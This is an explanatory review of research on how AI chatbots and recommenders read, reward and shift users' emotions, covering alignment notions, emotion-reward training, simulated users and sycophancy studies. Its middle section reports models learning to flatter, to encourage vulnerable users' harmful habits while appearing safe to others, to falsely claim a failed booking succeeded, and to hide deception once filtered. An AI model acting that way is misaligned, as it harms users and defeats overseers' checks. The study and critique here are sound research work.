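Earlier researchers disagreed about how long a system's horizon should be. Some, including Krueger and colleagues, wanted to keep it short, while others gave examples in which a longer horizon removed a bad incentive. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects.

With a longer horizon, a system can learn more kinds of influence. It can't learn a ten-step method of persuasion if its training covers only five steps. A longer horizon also gives the later gains from influence more time to outweigh the early losses, as with Bob and with the irritating cheerfulness in the invented example. For cases with two selves and a one-way change between them, Carroll and colleagues proved that if the average score after the change can exceed the best average without it, causing the change always scores higher over a long enough horizon.

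The third effect works the other way, because a longer horizon can reveal that influence hurts the system's later results. Clickbait earns more clicks today but disappoints readers, who then respond less to everything the system shows. A one-step system always chooses clickbait, but counting enough later steps makes clickbait the worse choice. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A chatbot's flattery could work similarly if it pleases people at first but later makes them trust the chatbot less.

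Whether a system gains by changing a user's emotions also depends on how long the change takes. A mood can change within a conversation, so a system that plans over one session may gain by changing it. A user's emotional baseline would presumably take weeks to shift, so a system would have to plan over weeks to aim for that. Limiting planning to one session would therefore prevent deliberate steering of baselines but not of moods.

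### Eight answers to whose judgement counts

Since no horizon solves the problem, Carroll and colleagues compared eight notions of alignment, which are rules for what the system should maximize when a person's judgements change. The table shows what the system would choose for Bob under each rule if he starts as his ordinary self and the horizon is longer than two steps.

| Notion | Whose judgement counts | Choice for Bob | Main weakness |
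|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self at each moment | Convert him | Favours moving people to selves that give higher scores |
| Final reward | The last self, looking back | Convert him | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The first self | Leave him alone | Holds people to their first wishes |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves he would have had without the system | Leave him alone | Gives up on improving those selves, and can still permit harmful influence |
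| Constrained real-time reward | The self at each moment, but the system may not alter how the person changes | Leave him alone | Often permits little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The present self, for one step | Leave him alone | Still chooses clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One self that the designers consider correct | Depends on the self they choose | Requires a moral judgement, and can still move people away from the chosen self |
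| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become | Leave him alone | Often permits only inaction |

Rules that protect Bob can fail other people. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, and he would hate the life once he had it. Initial reward, which judges outcomes by a person's original preferences, pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. If someone starts out believing conspiracy theories, it keeps him believing them. Retraining the system may not help, since a person whose views it has fixed in place may ask for more of the same.

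Final reward resembles the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings, because raters judge a reply after reading it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this can encourage chatbots to flatter and to hide information. Later training experiments examined this possibility more directly.

ParetoUD is their own proposal. The "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which requires that for every self θ

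expected score of the system's plan ≥ expected score of doing nothing

The system must choose a passing plan for which no other passing plan is better for one self and at least as good for the others. This allows influence that all the selves welcome. But one self with a strong objection can block every plan except inaction, which is the only plan that passes for Bob.

The eight failures don't prove that a ninth rule would fail, and the examples are deliberately simple. A stronger argument comes from the example of Diana, whom an AI trainer can nudge to exercise when she is tired and scrolling on the couch. When she is tired, she doesn't want nudges, but when she has energy, she wants the trainer to nudge her even at times when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues gave her exactly the same numbers as Bob. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana but leave Bob alone, and no rule that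 uses only the numbers can do both.

One possible objection is that the numbers leave out relevant facts, such as whether the new beliefs are true or the exercise is healthy. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might distinguish the cases, but doubt that designers could collect all the relevant information in practice. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without a general theory of whose judgement counts.

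### One user, two judgements of a mood

Suppose the person who talks to the chatbot every evening has just been through a breakup. On the first evening, they want quiet company and would resent any attempt to cheer them up. If the chatbot steadily encouraged them anyway, within two months they would be more cheerful, back in touch with friends, and glad that it had persisted. If it constantly soothed them instead, they would be calm and reluctant to see anyone else, but just as glad, so they could give the chatbot the same rating in either case.

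Either change scores well under real-time and final reward if the later ratings are high enough and the horizon is long enough. Initial reward scores every conversation by what the person wanted on the first evening, so the chatbot keeps offering subdued company to someone who may no longer need it. Natural shifts reward scores each conversation as the person would have judged it if they had never used the chatbot. That suits a bad spell that would have passed anyway, but it is less helpful for a depression that would have lasted. The constrained version forbids any change to how the person's feelings would have developed, which may rule out comforting them at all. ParetoUD permits encouragement only if the person, as they were on the first evening, would also rate it no worse than having no chatbot.

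The person could settle some of this beforehand by saying, in a good week, how the chatbot should treat them in a bad one. Carroll and colleagues note that their model has no direct way to represent such wishes about being influenced. Even if it did, somebody would have to decide whether wishes stated in a good week may override what the person wants in a bad one.

It also matters whether the system changes a person's mood or their emotional baseline. Carroll and colleagues include emotions in θ because current methods of learning from feedback pick them up, but they doubt that passing states such as feeling full after a meal should count as changes in what a person wants. A passing low mood may be similar. Lücke and colleagues found that, on average, only about a fifth of an evening's shift in negative affect remains the next morning, so the person can then judge the conversation from close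 to their usual state. If their baseline has shifted, the influence is still present whenever they are asked, so the judgement has to draw on what they said before they started using the chatbot, or on how similar people fared without it.

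## Chatbots trained on how users feel

By 2019, researchers were rewarding chatbots for their users' feelings. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) collected 14,232 pairs of user messages and bot replies from people's online chats with more than 40 small dialogue models. They scored a reply higher if the user's next message was positive, the conversation went on longer, the user typed more words, or the user laughed, which a program detected by counting each "ha". They then used reinforcement learning to train new bots on these records, and 90 paid workers chatted with the bots and rated them.

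Without a constraint on their wording, the bots learned to ask a question in every turn, because questions also earned reward, and to fill every reply to the maximum length with near-nonsense. Jaques and colleagues therefore added a penalty for wording to which an ordinary language model assigns a low probability. The bots then wrote plausible sentences and became polite and cheerful.

They also trained eight bots, each on a single reward. The bot rewarded for positive sentiment in users got the highest total rating, 15.4 out of 35. Among the bots rewarded for users' reactions, the next best got 13.7. Each figure has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so the lead is uncertain.

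*Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020) repeated the comparison with about 45,000 pairs and 80 workers, and most of the lead disappeared. The table shows five of the eight bots. The last column combines several signs of a positive reaction in users' messages, with 0 as the average.

| What earned reward | Quality (out of 7) | Total rating (out of 35) | Users' positive reactions |
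|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment in users | 2.60 | 14.4 | 0.05 |
| Users' laughter | 2.53 | 14.3 | 0.01 |
| Users' votes on replies | 2.53 | 14.5 | −0.07 |
| The bot's own cheerfulness | 1.90 | 12.1 | 0.14 |
| Not repeating itself | 2.48 | 15.5 | 0.05 |

The sentiment bot still had the highest score for quality, though narrowly, and the bot trained on votes had a slightly higher total. The original model, which had none of this training, did better than all of them, with a total of 16.0. Jaques and colleagues suspect that training had limited the bots to the few kinds of conversation that had gone well before, which made them repetitive.

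Of the eight bots, the one rewarded for its own cheerfulness drew the most positive reactions but got the lowest ratings. People probably tend to answer a warm message warmly, whatever they think of the conversation. The program that scored sentiment was trained to predict emojis in tweets, so it measured the tone of a message, which may differ from how the writer felt.

These bots would have earned little reward by changing what users wanted, and it was much easier to get users to be polite. The bots learned from a fixed record of short chats, and the 2020 experiments used a discount factor (γ) of 0.5, with each word of a reply counting as a step. A reward ten words ahead therefore counted about a thousandth as much as an immediate one.

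### A simulated user with an emotion score

Real reactions are slow to collect, so later researchers turned to simulated users, language models that play a person during training. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, used one to train a chatbot for emotional support. A training conversation goes like this:

1. A language model invents a persona, with a name, age, job, hobbies and way of speaking, and a detailed story about something that is troubling this person.
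2. The story includes a hidden intention. The persona may want advice that really helps, for example, or someone to listen, or to hear that they were not at fault. The simulated user must not reveal this outright.
3. The chatbot replies to the simulated user's message.
4. The simulator assesses what the reply was meant to convey, whether it fits the hidden intention, and how the persona would feel about it. It then moves an emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100, up or down by at most 10 points.
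5. The simulator writes the persona's next message in a mood that matches the score. The conversation ends when the score reaches 100 or falls very low, or after ten turns at most.
6. The final score, divided by 100, is the chatbot's reward for the whole conversation.

Training on 500 such scenarios raised the score of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 13.3 to 79.2 on a benchmark of emotional-support conversations. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger Google model, scored 82.4. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76 to 9 percent, and the model lost only about a point on a mathematics test. But the benchmark uses the same kind of simulated user as the training, so the result shows that the chatbot learned to please simulated users and is only weak evidence of how it would affect real people. The gain was smaller on everyday chat, which the training didn't cover,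 with the score rising from 37.8 to 62.1.

The chatbot's style also changed, from structured, solution-focused replies at the start to ones that praised the user far more often and put into words feelings the user had only hinted at. It still rarely gave advice, but in the best version advice now tended to raise the emotion score. Wang and colleagues describe the change in style as a move "from shallow solutions to genuine empathy".

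The reward alone doesn't justify that description. The simulator's instructions define the score as how much the persona enjoys and engages with the conversation, and the persona's problem never changes. In 66 of the 500 scenarios the persona wants to hear that they were not at fault, and in 57 they want praise. So in about a quarter of the scenarios, the chatbot earns the reward by agreeing with or praising the persona, whether or not the persona deserves it.

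The chatbot can raise this reward by making the conversation pleasant without addressing the simulated user's problem. It can't raise the reward by changing the user's standards, because the hidden intention stays the same throughout. Real people's wishes can change, so with them the chatbot could raise the same reward in both ways.

Wang and colleagues also tried a stricter simulated user, which reacted positively to 33 percent of a set of supportive replies, compared with 52 percent for the standard one. Training with the stricter user produced a worse chatbot, even when a stricter user did the final scoring (44.7, against 59.6 for the chatbot trained with the standard user). They suggest that a strict user reacts positively too rarely for a weak model to learn which replies work. If so, developers have a reason to train on simulated users who are easy to please.

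### Scoring a reply against its alternatives

Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, reward improvement rather than a high score. Their system, LUSTER, helps users with practical tasks such as finding a place that meets their requirements and booking it. At each turn, it drafts several replies to the same message. A simulator predicts the user's next emotion after each draft and scores it 1 if positive, 0 if neutral and −1 if negative. The reward, which they call the emotion advantage, is

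(score of this reply − average score of all the drafts) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

Suppose four drafts score 1, 0, 0 and −1. The average is 0 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the best draft gets a reward of about 1.4 and the worst gets about −1.4. If all four drafts would leave the user equally happy or equally annoyed, the system learns nothing from that turn.

The emotion advantage removes one reason for a system to change its users. The system gains nothing from a user who would be cheerful whatever it wrote. It also gains nothing later from having made a user easier to please, because each comparison starts from the user's current state. It could still gain by lowering the user's standards within a single reply, if that made the user's next message happier. The drawback of this protection is that the emotion advantage covers only the next message, so a reply that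 annoys the user now and helps tomorrow gets no credit for the later benefit.

A system trained on the emotion advantage alone can still please the user at the expense of the task. When Feng and colleagues trained LUSTER this way, average user sentiment rose from 0.342 to 0.404 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the share of completed tasks fell from 54.7 to 49.0 percent. They suggest that the simulated user could be happy with a reply that contained invented or missing information. With a different underlying language model, however, the same training raised task completion slightly.

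Adding a second reward for completing the task raised completion to 58.0 percent and kept a little of the gain in sentiment. This remedy works only when success can be measured separately from sentiment. A program can check whether a booking went through, but not whether a conversation helped someone through a breakup.

Feng and colleagues also tested the full system on paid participants, who rated their feelings after the conversation at 4.22 out of 5, compared with 4.05 for the version without emotion training. The researchers report a statistically significant improvement only over an older system, so it remains uncertain whether the emotion reward benefits real users.

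A third approach is to infer what kind of empathy each user wants. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, argue that users can't reliably say this themselves. Someone may claim to like enthusiastic replies but, under stress, want calm and practical help. The researchers therefore trained a language model to act as a judge. It reads the recent conversation, infers a profile of the user and compares the chatbot's new reply with a reference reply. The chatbot earns a reward only if the judge rates its reply as better for that user.

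The chatbot earns a second reward for sounding human. At first, Zhang and colleagues used existing language models to judge this, and the reward kept rising while the replies became strange. They then trained their own judge on human and machine-written messages, including some with mismatched contexts, so that it would check whether a reply both sounded human and made sense.

During training, each reply answers a conversation that has already taken place, so the chatbot can't get a higher reward by changing the user first. Once the chatbot is in use, the conversations the judge reads include the chatbot's own past replies. If months of soothing have taught someone to expect it, the judge may infer that they want it, and a developer who retrains on those conversations would reward more soothing. This is close to what Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward.

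### When some users reward harm

Simulated users can also show what a chatbot learns from people who like replies that are bad for them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had simulated users give a thumbs up or down to replies from a safety-trained version of Llama 3. They then trained the model to give more replies like the approved ones and fewer like the rejected ones, and repeated the cycle with new conversations.

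Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model learned to encourage users who wanted approval for destructive habits, and to agree with political views, however extreme. When a booking tool failed, it learned to tell the user that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of booking.

One setting comes close to an induced shift. The simulated user was undecided about doing something harmful for the first time. Users who went ahead enjoyed it, at least at first, and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. In this setting, then, the model did get higher ratings by changing the user. Williams and colleagues concede that the set-up is unrealistic, and the change took only two turns.

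In another experiment, only 2 percent of the simulated users in therapy-like conversations rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from background descriptions that portrayed them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. It gave them harmful encouragement and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The result held with other cues too. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model scored the same as before training. Similarly, a chatbot could keep a few vulnerable users in a bad state while the average user's mood improved, and a developer who looked only at averages would miss it.

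Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in the booking task, the chatbot then replaced its lies about the booking with subtler attempts to put the user off, which are harder to detect.

Williams and colleagues instructed the simulated users to reward these replies, so the experiments don't show how many real people would. They also trained the model to look only one or two turns ahead. They tried up to ten, but the training was too unstable to produce a clear increase in harm. The basic result also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

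A later study of simulated users with exploitable feedback, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), found that safety training could increase or reduce harmful behaviour, depending on the design of the simulated environment. It also found that users who wanted encouragement gave lower scores to hedging and evasion and higher scores to replies that asked questions. In political conversations, the score depended mostly on agreement with the user's beliefs. A measure of harm explained only part of the reward, so a model could earn some of it through style alone.

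### Ratings from real users

The best-known case from a deployed chatbot is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released it in late April 2025 and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In May, the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and several other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. It also believed that users' ratings can favour agreeable replies. The ratings therefore probably contributed to the flattery.

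OpenAI also acknowledged that the model had been fuelling anger and reinforcing negative emotions. This resembles the worry about the evening chatbot, but OpenAI's account includes no measurements of users' moods. The update had looked good in the company's tests, and the users who tried it before the full release seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt it was slightly off.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes another live system, a chatbot that its developers trained to write replies users were likely to mark with a "Love" reaction. These reactions rose by up to 28 percent. At the strongest setting, the chatbot also wrote stylized "Bye!" messages in 2.8 percent of turns, four times the usual rate. Friendly goodbyes evidently attract affection but hardly keep a conversation going, so rewarding a chatbot for being loved can conflict with rewarding it for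 long use. The developers mention retention as a signal to explore next.

### What a simulated user leaves out

Real people behave somewhat differently from the simulated ones. Feng and colleagues found that their paid participants wrote much shorter requests than the simulator did, apparently because they wanted to finish the task quickly. Real users can also get bored or go talk to a friend.

A bigger difference is that a simulated user doesn't exist between conversations. The persona in *RLVER* lasts ten turns at most, with no next day and no emotional baseline to return to. Training on such users can show that a chatbot adapts to the feelings it detects and comes to favour whatever earns a high score, but not that its replies change people's feelings beyond the moment, which is the third of the four conditions.

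Researchers could simulate a user over several months, using the estimates from Lücke and colleagues for ordinary emotional carry-over. But they would also need to know how much weeks of soothing or flattery change a person's emotional baseline, if at all. Without measurements from real people, they would have to guess the size of that effect, and the simulation's results would only reflect their guess.

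## Laboratory tests of reading and changing feelings

Experiments with real people can show whether a system reads feelings correctly and whether its replies change them. Most last only minutes or hours, so they can't show whether a change in feeling lasts.

### How well machines read feelings

Developers usually train emotion detectors on labels from observers, who judge how a speaker sounds, which may differ from what the speaker feels. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, trained speech and text models on observers' ratings of podcast clips and tested them on 273 monologues whose speakers had rated their own feelings. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the models' agreement with the speakers was close to 0 for arousal and about 0.3 for valence.

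Human observers did no better. Their ratings of the same monologues didn't agree with the speakers' own ratings on arousal, and agreed at 0.30 to 0.35 on valence. A more powerful model trained on observers' labels might therefore predict those labels better without predicting what speakers feel any better.

Valence was much easier to read when the subject mattered to the speaker. El-Tawil and colleagues had a language model score each monologue from 1 to 5 for personal significance. The best model's agreement on valence reached 0.8 for monologues with the top score but was near 0 for those with the two lowest scores. Conversations in which people tell a chatbot about their own troubles would probably score high, so the chatbot could detect fairly well whether they felt good or bad, even if it could not detect how stirred up they were.

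Words are a better guide to emotion than faces, at least in conversation with a machine. In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents*, Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues (2026) had 20 people aged 22 to 90 each hold two conversations of about five minutes with a humanoid robot. A program that read their faces was 23.8 percent accurate at identifying the emotions they reported, compared with 16.7 percent for guessing. GPT-4, an older language model, was 45 percent accurate using their words, even though it had more emotions to choose from.

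The face program labelled people disgusted in five of the eight cases in which they reported feeling attentive, apparently because people look serious when they concentrate. GPT-4 recognized 12 of the 14 cases in which people felt happy but missed 14 of the 17 in which they felt calm or attentive. It also sometimes confused the emotion in a story with the current mood of the person telling it. People can miss quiet feelings in text too. In the staged customer-service chats of *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), outside readers sometimes judged messages neutral when the customers reported annoyance.

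### Strong feelings, weak signals

Body sensors might avoid these problems, because people can't easily fake a heart rate. Argasiński tested this in virtual reality with 20 adults, most of whom had little experience with the technology. They sorted the victims of a bus crash by urgency while the system staged six distressing events, based on incidents that paramedics and firefighters had described. After each event, participants rated their valence and arousal on nine-point scales and six emotions on seven-point scales. Inexpensive sensors recorded heart activity and skin conductance, which rises with sweating.

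The table shows the size of each change, measured as the average change divided by how much the change varied between people. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Event | Felt valence | Felt arousal | Skin conductance | Heart rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | −1.34 | 0.21 | 1.23 | −1.33 |
| Panicking victim | −1.11 | 0.28 | 0.76 | −0.39 |
| Aggressive bystander | −1.32 | 0.11 | 0.64 | −0.45 |
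| Bystanders filming | −1.23 | 0.03 | 0.42 | −0.53 |
| Miscarriage | −1.72 | −0.13 | 0.18 | −0.47 |
| Scream | −1.21 | 0.11 | 0.27 | −0.93 |

Every event made people feel much worse. They felt anger at the bystander, fear at the explosion, and sadness and guilt at the miscarriage. Felt arousal barely changed. The bodily signals responded mainly to sudden or loud events, and the miscarriage, which upset people most, produced almost no change in skin conductance. Within each person, changes in valence correlated only weakly with changes in skin conductance (0.13, which could be chance).

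Every event was unpleasant and lowered valence by a similar amount, which makes the low correlation less surprising. The study didn't test whether the sensors could be used to distinguish pleasant events from unpleasant ones. Participants also rated their arousal after each event, so a brief spike could have passed by then. The system staged events in random order, not in response to the sensor readings, so the experiment tested the two halves of an affective loop separately.

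### What a poor sensor does to the loop

Suppose a training simulator is designed to keep a trainee's stress moderate and measures that stress by skin conductance. After an event like the miscarriage, the simulator would register little stress and might add another distressing event, even though the trainee was already very upset.

The effect on a chatbot that mirrors its user depends on the kind of error. In the earlier invented example, mirroring at g = 1 moved the user's resting point from 0.25 to 0.5. If the chatbot's reading has nothing to do with the user's mood and averages zero, the feedback disappears. The mood settles around 0.25 again, with extra random swings. But if the chatbot reads every mood as one point lower than it is, the rule becomes

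next m = 0.6m + 0.2 × (0.5 + m − 1) = 0.8m − 0.1

and the user settles at −0.5. A chatbot with a cheerful default tone would then keep its user below their emotional baseline, because it keeps answering a sadness that isn't there. So random error weakens the worry about adaptive systems, while consistent error can create a new version of it. The face program in Dragut and colleagues' study made the second kind of error.

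### How a small bias in labels grows

A detector can learn a consistent error from the people who label its training data. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each for half a second, and asked whether each set was, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time. An image-recognition model trained on their answers gave that answer for 65 percent of new sets.

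The model amplified the bias because the labels were noisy. When the input doesn't indicate the right answer, a model makes the fewest errors by choosing the more common one. Glickman and Sharot checked this by training the model on two artificial sets of labels, both with a 3-point bias toward sadness. The model reproduced the 3-point bias when the labels were otherwise accurate, but answered "more sad" every time when they were otherwise random. Observers' labels for feelings are noisy, so emotion detectors may also amplify bias.

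The bias then spread to new people. Another 50 participants first judged sets on their own and answered "more sad" 49.9 percent of the time. In each of 300 further trials, they gave an answer, saw the model's answer and could then change theirs. The answers they gave before seeing the model's were "more sad" 56.3 percent of the time overall and 61.4 percent in the last block. When the answers shown came from other people instead of the model, the rate did not clearly rise (51.5 percent, against 50.6 before).

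Both the model's stronger bias and its reputation mattered. Participants who saw the model's answers but believed they came from a person ended at 55.3 percent, and those who saw human answers labelled as AI ended at 54.6 percent. In a separate task with moving dots, people thought a biased program had influenced them less than an accurate one, although it had influenced them just as much. The accurate program made people's own judgements more accurate, so the same kind of learning can also help them.

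These experiments tested how people judge emotion in other people's faces, not what they feel themselves, so participants who learned to see more sadness may not have become sadder. Users may also not adopt a chatbot's reading of their own mood, since they know far more about it than participants knew about 12 faces seen for half a second. The researchers didn't retrain the model on the new participants' answers, so the experiment covers only one turn of the loop.

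### Whether conversations change feelings

Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, come closer to testing a full loop. They had 334 people each hold three conversations of about five minutes with a GPT-4 chatbot on assigned topics such as gratitude, guilt or depression. Another 193 people wrote about the same topics for a minute each. For nine of the twelve topics, people were happier after the conversations than after writing. The advantage was about 7 points larger for negative topics than for positive ones, on a happiness scale from 0 to 100.

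The chatbot mirrored its users and was usually more cheerful than they were. On a tone scale from 0 to 10, its average tone in a conversation was roughly 3.9 + 0.59 × the user's, so a gloomy user at 2 would get replies averaging about 5. Each side's tone predicted the tone of the other's next message equally strongly. On negative topics, users' messages became more positive during the conversation, as the invented model would predict for a chatbot that mirrors its users but is cheerful by default.

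But on positive topics, the users' tone became slightly less positive while the chatbot's stayed the same. People who have just described the worst or best moment they can remember may return to their ordinary mood whoever they are talking to. The conversations also lasted about five times as long as the writing, which gave people more time to recover from a painful memory. Heffner and colleagues don't describe assigning people to the two groups at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. The average age was 45 in the chatbot group and 37 in the writing group. The result is reasonable evidence that a short chat can leave people feeling better than a short writing task does, but weaker evidence that the chatbot's tone was the cause.

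### Moving between good and bad moods

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding dynamic emotional valence in GenAI interactions*, followed 46 students who used AI systems for an academic writing task. They classified the student's state at each turn as negative, neutral or positive, and three experts rated the quality of each AI reply as low, medium or high. The classifications gave 880 transitions from one state to the next.

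Luo and colleagues modeled the transitions with a Markov chain, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state. They added the quality of the latest reply as a second factor. They also split the students by emotional stability, which is how well a person stays calm under stress. The table shows the most likely next state for a student who is currently neutral.

| Quality of the reply | Less stable students | More stable students |
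|---|---|---|
| Low | Negative (88%) | Neutral (78%) |
| Medium | Negative (72%) | Positive (44%) |
| High | Positive (88%) | Positive (90%) |

After a low-quality reply, a neutral student in the less stable group had an 88 percent chance of becoming negative, a 10 percent chance of staying neutral and a 2 percent chance of becoming positive. If the next reply was high-quality, a negative student had only a 7 percent chance of staying negative. Multiplying the chances along each path gives the student a 6 to 9 percent chance overall of being negative after both replies, so in this model one good reply almost cancels the effect of a bad one.

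For the less stable students, the odds of a negative next state rather than a neutral one were about 33 times as high after a low-quality reply as after a high-quality one, though the plausible range is wide, from about 10 to 108. The more stable students showed no clear difference in these odds, but low-quality replies made a positive next state much less likely for them. The percentages are rough too, because the 880 transitions are divided among two groups, three levels of quality and three starting states, with about 49 per combination on average.

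These changes probably have little to do with emotional adaptation. Students may feel better because good answers move their essays forward. The method of measurement makes this explanation even more likely. A language model classified the students' states from their prompts and from interviews held afterwards. One example of a positive state is the prompt "This is a good idea, keep going," which expresses approval of an answer but is weak evidence of mood. Students who finished successfully may also have remembered earlier moments as better than they were.

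Frustration could also lead to worse replies, because a frustrated student may write a worse prompt. Luo and colleagues didn't assign reply quality at random, so they can't separate this effect from the effect of replies on mood. Adding the state before last didn't improve their model, which would fit moods that depend mainly on the most recent state. However, they fitted the two versions to different numbers of transitions, so the comparison is unreliable. The model also keeps its probabilities fixed, so it can't show a student's usual mood drifting over time.

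### Coming back for approval

People may return to a chatbot because it approves of them, regardless of how it affects their mood. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy, or excessive agreement and flattery, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which was published in *Science* in 2026. According to Hopkins, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, the published version reports that 11 leading models affirmed what users had done 49 percent more often than people did. The news site The Decoder describes someone who had hung their trash on a tree in a park without trash cans. The most popular human reply said that visitors were supposed to take their trash home, while GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

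Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute described to them in writing, then read an AI reply that either took their side or said they were wrong. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version to treat the person's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified.

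| Effect of approval compared with disapproval | Written dispute | Live conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the replies | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Stated likelihood of using the AI again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

The approval seems to have mattered more than a friendly manner. In the first experiment, Cheng and colleagues also varied whether the reply sounded like a close friend or a machine, and the tone made no difference to how people judged the dispute. Making a chatbot less friendly would therefore not necessarily make it less sycophantic.

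This is good evidence for one way of meeting the fourth condition, that something favours the states a system handles well. If people rate approving replies more highly and intend to come back for them, both their habits and training on their ratings will favour such replies. But the comparison exaggerates the advantage of flattery, because the alternative always disapproved of the user. A sympathetic reply that took no side might have done just as well. The participants also only stated their intentions, which people don't always act on.

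The approving chatbot took everyone's side whatever their mood, so it didn't adapt to feelings. Someone who leaves a conversation more certain they were right and less willing to apologize might well stay angry for longer, but Cheng and colleagues didn't measure mood.

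## What recommender feeds do to mood

Experiments on feeds can be far larger than laboratory tests of chatbots, because a company can change what people see while they use its service as usual. Facebook did this to 689,003 people for one week in January 2012. It left some of their friends' emotional posts out of their news feeds and counted the emotional words in their own posts. In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) interpreted the results as emotional contagion, the spread of feelings from one person to another.

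### A very small effect and a large dispute

A program classed a post as positive if it contained at least one positive word from a standard list, and as negative if it contained at least one negative word. Some users' feeds left out positive posts and others' left out negative ones, each with a probability between 10 and 90 percent, depending on the user. Positive posts were about twice as common as negative ones, so each group had its own comparison group, whose feeds left out a similar share of posts at random.

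When positive posts were missing, the share of positive words in people's own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When negative posts were missing, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. The largest of these effects was 0.02 standard deviations, about a fiftieth of the typical distance between one person and the average. Kramer and colleagues argue that even tiny effects matter on a platform of Facebook's size. That may be true of the total effect across all users, but a change this small is weak evidence on whether a feed can hold any one person in a mood.

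People also wrote 3.3 percent less when positive posts were missing from their feeds, and 0.3 percent less when negative posts were missing. A company that wanted people to post more would therefore have a reason to keep emotional posts in its feed, especially positive ones.

The paper caused an outcry. *Emotional Contagion*, a case study of the experiment, says the two main objections were that users had agreed only to Facebook's standard terms and that no outside body had meaningfully reviewed the ethics. Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked, had decided that its review rules didn't apply because Facebook ran the experiment for internal purposes. Within weeks, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the federal rules on human research, but that its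 methods may not have been fully consistent with informed consent and the right to opt out.

The word counts are a bigger problem for the question of lasting moods. *Does counting emotion words on online social networks provide a window into people's subjective experience of emotion?* challenges the assumption that the emotional words in people's posts reflect how they feel. Researchers who compared such counts with mood questionnaires found low correlations for typical users. Someone whose friends all seem gloomy may hold back good news out of tact without feeling any different. The experiment also did not account for each user's mood, so it tested only whether a feed's tone changes what people write.

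### A loop without a recommender

People can create a feedback loop on their own through what they choose to read. Kelly and Sharot (2024), in *Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health*, asked volunteers to browse the web, rate their mood before and after, and share their browsing history. A program scored the text of each page for negative words. In two studies, people in a worse mood chose more negative pages, and people who read more negative pages felt worse afterwards, after accounting for their earlier mood.

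Kelly and Sharot tested cause and effect in a third study, with 102 people. They gave 55 of them two very negative pages to read and the other 47 two neutral ones. Those who read the negative pages reported a worse mood. Everyone then browsed freely for ten minutes, and the first group chose pages that were more negative, with an average score of 0.034 compared with 0.026.

The researchers conclude that the worse mood led people to the negative pages, but they randomized only what people read. Someone who has just read about a disaster may look up more about it out of curiosity, whatever their mood. The study is therefore good evidence that negative reading worsens mood and leads to more negative reading, but weaker evidence that the worse mood causes the further reading.

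The second study, which had 400 mood ratings, allows a rough estimate of the loop's strength. People whose mood was one standard deviation lower chose pages about 0.10 standard deviations more negative. People who viewed pages one standard deviation more negative had moods about 0.09 standard deviations lower afterwards. Multiplying the two gives 0.009, so one trip around the loop returns less than 1 percent of a dip in mood. In the earlier invented example, mirroring at g = 1 returned 20 percent at every step, so the loop in ordinary browsing would need to be about twenty times as strong to match it. The true figure is probably higher than 1 percent, because the scores left out images, videos and most social media, but it would have to be much higher before the loop noticeably slowed recovery.

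A recommender could strengthen the loop between low mood and gloomy content. Someone browsing the web in a low mood has to look for gloomy pages, whereas a feed can supply them after the person hesitates slightly over one video. This is similar to the models of drifting interests, in which the user's reactions create the drift and the recommender sets its speed. Kelly and Sharot think that algorithms trained on past behaviour might prolong a user's emotional state. They also note that an algorithm may do the opposite and distract people from what they would otherwise have looked for.

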